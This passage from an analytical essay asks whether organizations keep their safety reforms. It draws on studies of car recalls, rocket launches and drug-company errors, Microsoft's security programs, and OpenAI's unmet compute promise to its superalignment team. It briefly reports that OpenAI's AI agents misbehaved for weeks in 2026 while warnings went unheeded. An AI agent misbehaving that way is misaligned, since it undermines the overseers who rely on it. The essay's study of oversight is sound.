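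Anthropic's decision also doesn't fit what Vaughan described, because the company weighed its rivals openly and explained its reasons. OpenAI's missed warnings in May 2026 fit better, since its agents misbehaved for weeks without obvious harm. But outsiders don't know whether the people who saw the warnings had become used to them or didn't pass them on.

### What happens after recalls, failed launches and drug errors

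Researchers have tried to measure how well organizations learn from failure and how quickly they forget. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Rhee studied every recall between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. A voluntary recall reduced a company's later forced recalls more than a forced recall did. Haunschild and Rhee attributed this partly to companies learning less deeply when someone else makes them act. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broader range.

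This is encouraging for developers that pause voluntarily, but a carmaker can reduce its forced recalls without making safer cars if it recalls cars before the government orders it to. Companies that volunteer may also already be better run.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which more than 400 failed. Organizations improved after failures but showed no clear improvement from successes. After one year, they kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure and 34 percent of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. At that rate, half of what they had learned from a failure would be gone in about six years. The study also found that organizations learned little from near misses and small failures.

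Those percentages come from a statistical model that may be unreliable. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual method, which relates each outcome to running totals of past successes and failures, on random data in which nobody could have learned anything. The method still tended to find significant learning from failure. This happens partly because every stretch between two failures consists of successes followed by a failure, which makes successes seem to raise the chance of failure and failures seem to bring improvement.

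The paper cites Madsen and Desai's study as an example of this approach but doesn't claim to refute their results, since their adjustments may have reduced the problem. Applying a corrected method to more than 111,000 liver transplants, the paper found no direct evidence of learning from patients' deaths.

The most direct study of relapse is *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler. They followed 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004, 48 of which had a serious error in that period, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or a new warning on a label. Those 48 companies then applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more articles connected to new trials. The extra caution later faded, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations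 Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). The researchers blamed staff turnover, complacency, reorganizations, pressure from investors and new executives.

Patents and articles show what a company is working on, not how safe its drugs are. A company may also test more after an error because the FDA demands it, then stop the extra tests when the FDA is satisfied. But the study compared the same companies at different times, which few studies of AI developers have been able to do.

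Another study of the drug industry suggests that inspections can prevent a relapse. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, by Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen, used FDA inspection records to measure how well factories followed their own quality procedures. Adherence tended to decline over time, but inspections halted the decline. Mergers seemed to make the decline worse, though a factory could improve if a healthier company bought it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. FDA inspections were both the remedy and the source of the data, so some of the improvement may reflect factories learning what inspectors look for.

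Failures to follow a procedure may also be especially hard to learn from. *Learning from Failures*, which covers 7,984 product recalls from 2000 to 2016, found that companies learned more from faulty designs than from faulty processes.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's server software. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, told companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. On January 15, 2002, Microsoft chairman Bill Gates told employees in a memo called "Trustworthy Computing" to choose security over adding features whenever the two conflicted.

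The next month Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features. It trained about 8,500 people to look for security flaws and then had them search the code. The halt lasted about two months, twice as long as planned, and Microsoft put its cost at about $100 million. The company needed to win back customers, but the halt at least partly qualifies as a safety shift because infected computers also attacked strangers' machines.

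Microsoft then made the exercise routine. From 2004, its Security Development Lifecycle required engineers to work out how somebody might attack a product, check its code with automated tools, and pass a final security review before release. Two Microsoft engineers, Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, reported that Windows Server 2003 needed 24 serious security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. In 2014 Microsoft disbanded its Trustworthy Computing group during a round of layoffs and divided the group's work among other departments, but kept the procedures.

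In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the email of the American commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. This is close to what Rasmussen described, because stopping the replacements avoided further outages and did no visible harm for two years.

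The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the break-in. In April 2024 it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. It also suggested that Microsoft put off new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

Microsoft designed its procedures from 2004 mainly for software that customers installed, and they may still have worked for that software. The hackers attacked the system that checks identities for Microsoft's online services. Boeing's reforms after 2019 had a similar gap. They concentrated on design, but the door plug failed because of factory work.

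Microsoft had begun a new security program in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, much as Gates had 22 years earlier. The company also tied part of senior executives' pay to security.

Yet 17 days after Nadella's memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved pictures of the user's screen. Researchers showed that a thief could easily read the saved data. Microsoft postponed the feature and released it widely in April 2025 with stronger protections. The delay suggests that security had gained some influence but hadn't yet changed how the company planned products, since Microsoft had announced Recall without these protections.

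The review board didn't last long enough to check Microsoft's progress. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over the next four years. This computing power was meant for a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

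The promise applied only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total grew fivefold, the promised amount would equal 4 percent of the new total. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule and gave no outsider the right to check, so managers could give the team less every quarter without publicly breaking the promise. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI never gave the team most of the promised computing power, so this wasn't a safety shift that weakened over time. Regular figures like the one Anthropic published for a single week in July 2026 would have exposed the shortfall.

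### What resists decay

| Form of change | Best evidence that it lasts | How it can fail | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Microsoft kept its security reviews for two decades | Employees follow them less closely, or the business moves beyond them | Moderate for survival, weak for effect |
| Staff with authority | A few individual cases | Management disbands the team or starves it of resources | Weak |
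| Outside inspection | FDA inspections halted decline at drug factories | Inspectors grow too close to the company, or lose their jobs | Moderate |
| Law | The 1962 drug law still requires approval before sale | Officials don't enforce it | Strong for survival, mixed for effect |

Law is the most durable of these because a new chief executive can't repeal it, and it usually binds competitors too. But a legal requirement can stay in force without changing companies' behavior much, as when drug companies posted most trial results late and the FDA fined nobody. The statistical evidence for inspection is stronger, but it comes from one industry, where the inspectors could also punish a company.

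Safety staff need a budget and authority that the executives they restrain can't take away. Microsoft and OpenAI both disbanded safety teams without breaking any law. Anthropic moved people to safety work in 2026, and it could likewise return them to their old jobs.

A procedure lasts longer when employees have to take a deliberate step to avoid it, as with OpenAI's Control Room, though the company can still loosen the procedure's requirements. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are short-term. If OpenAI renews them after a quiet winter, the renewals will be better evidence of lasting change than the original agreements, which it signed under political pressure.
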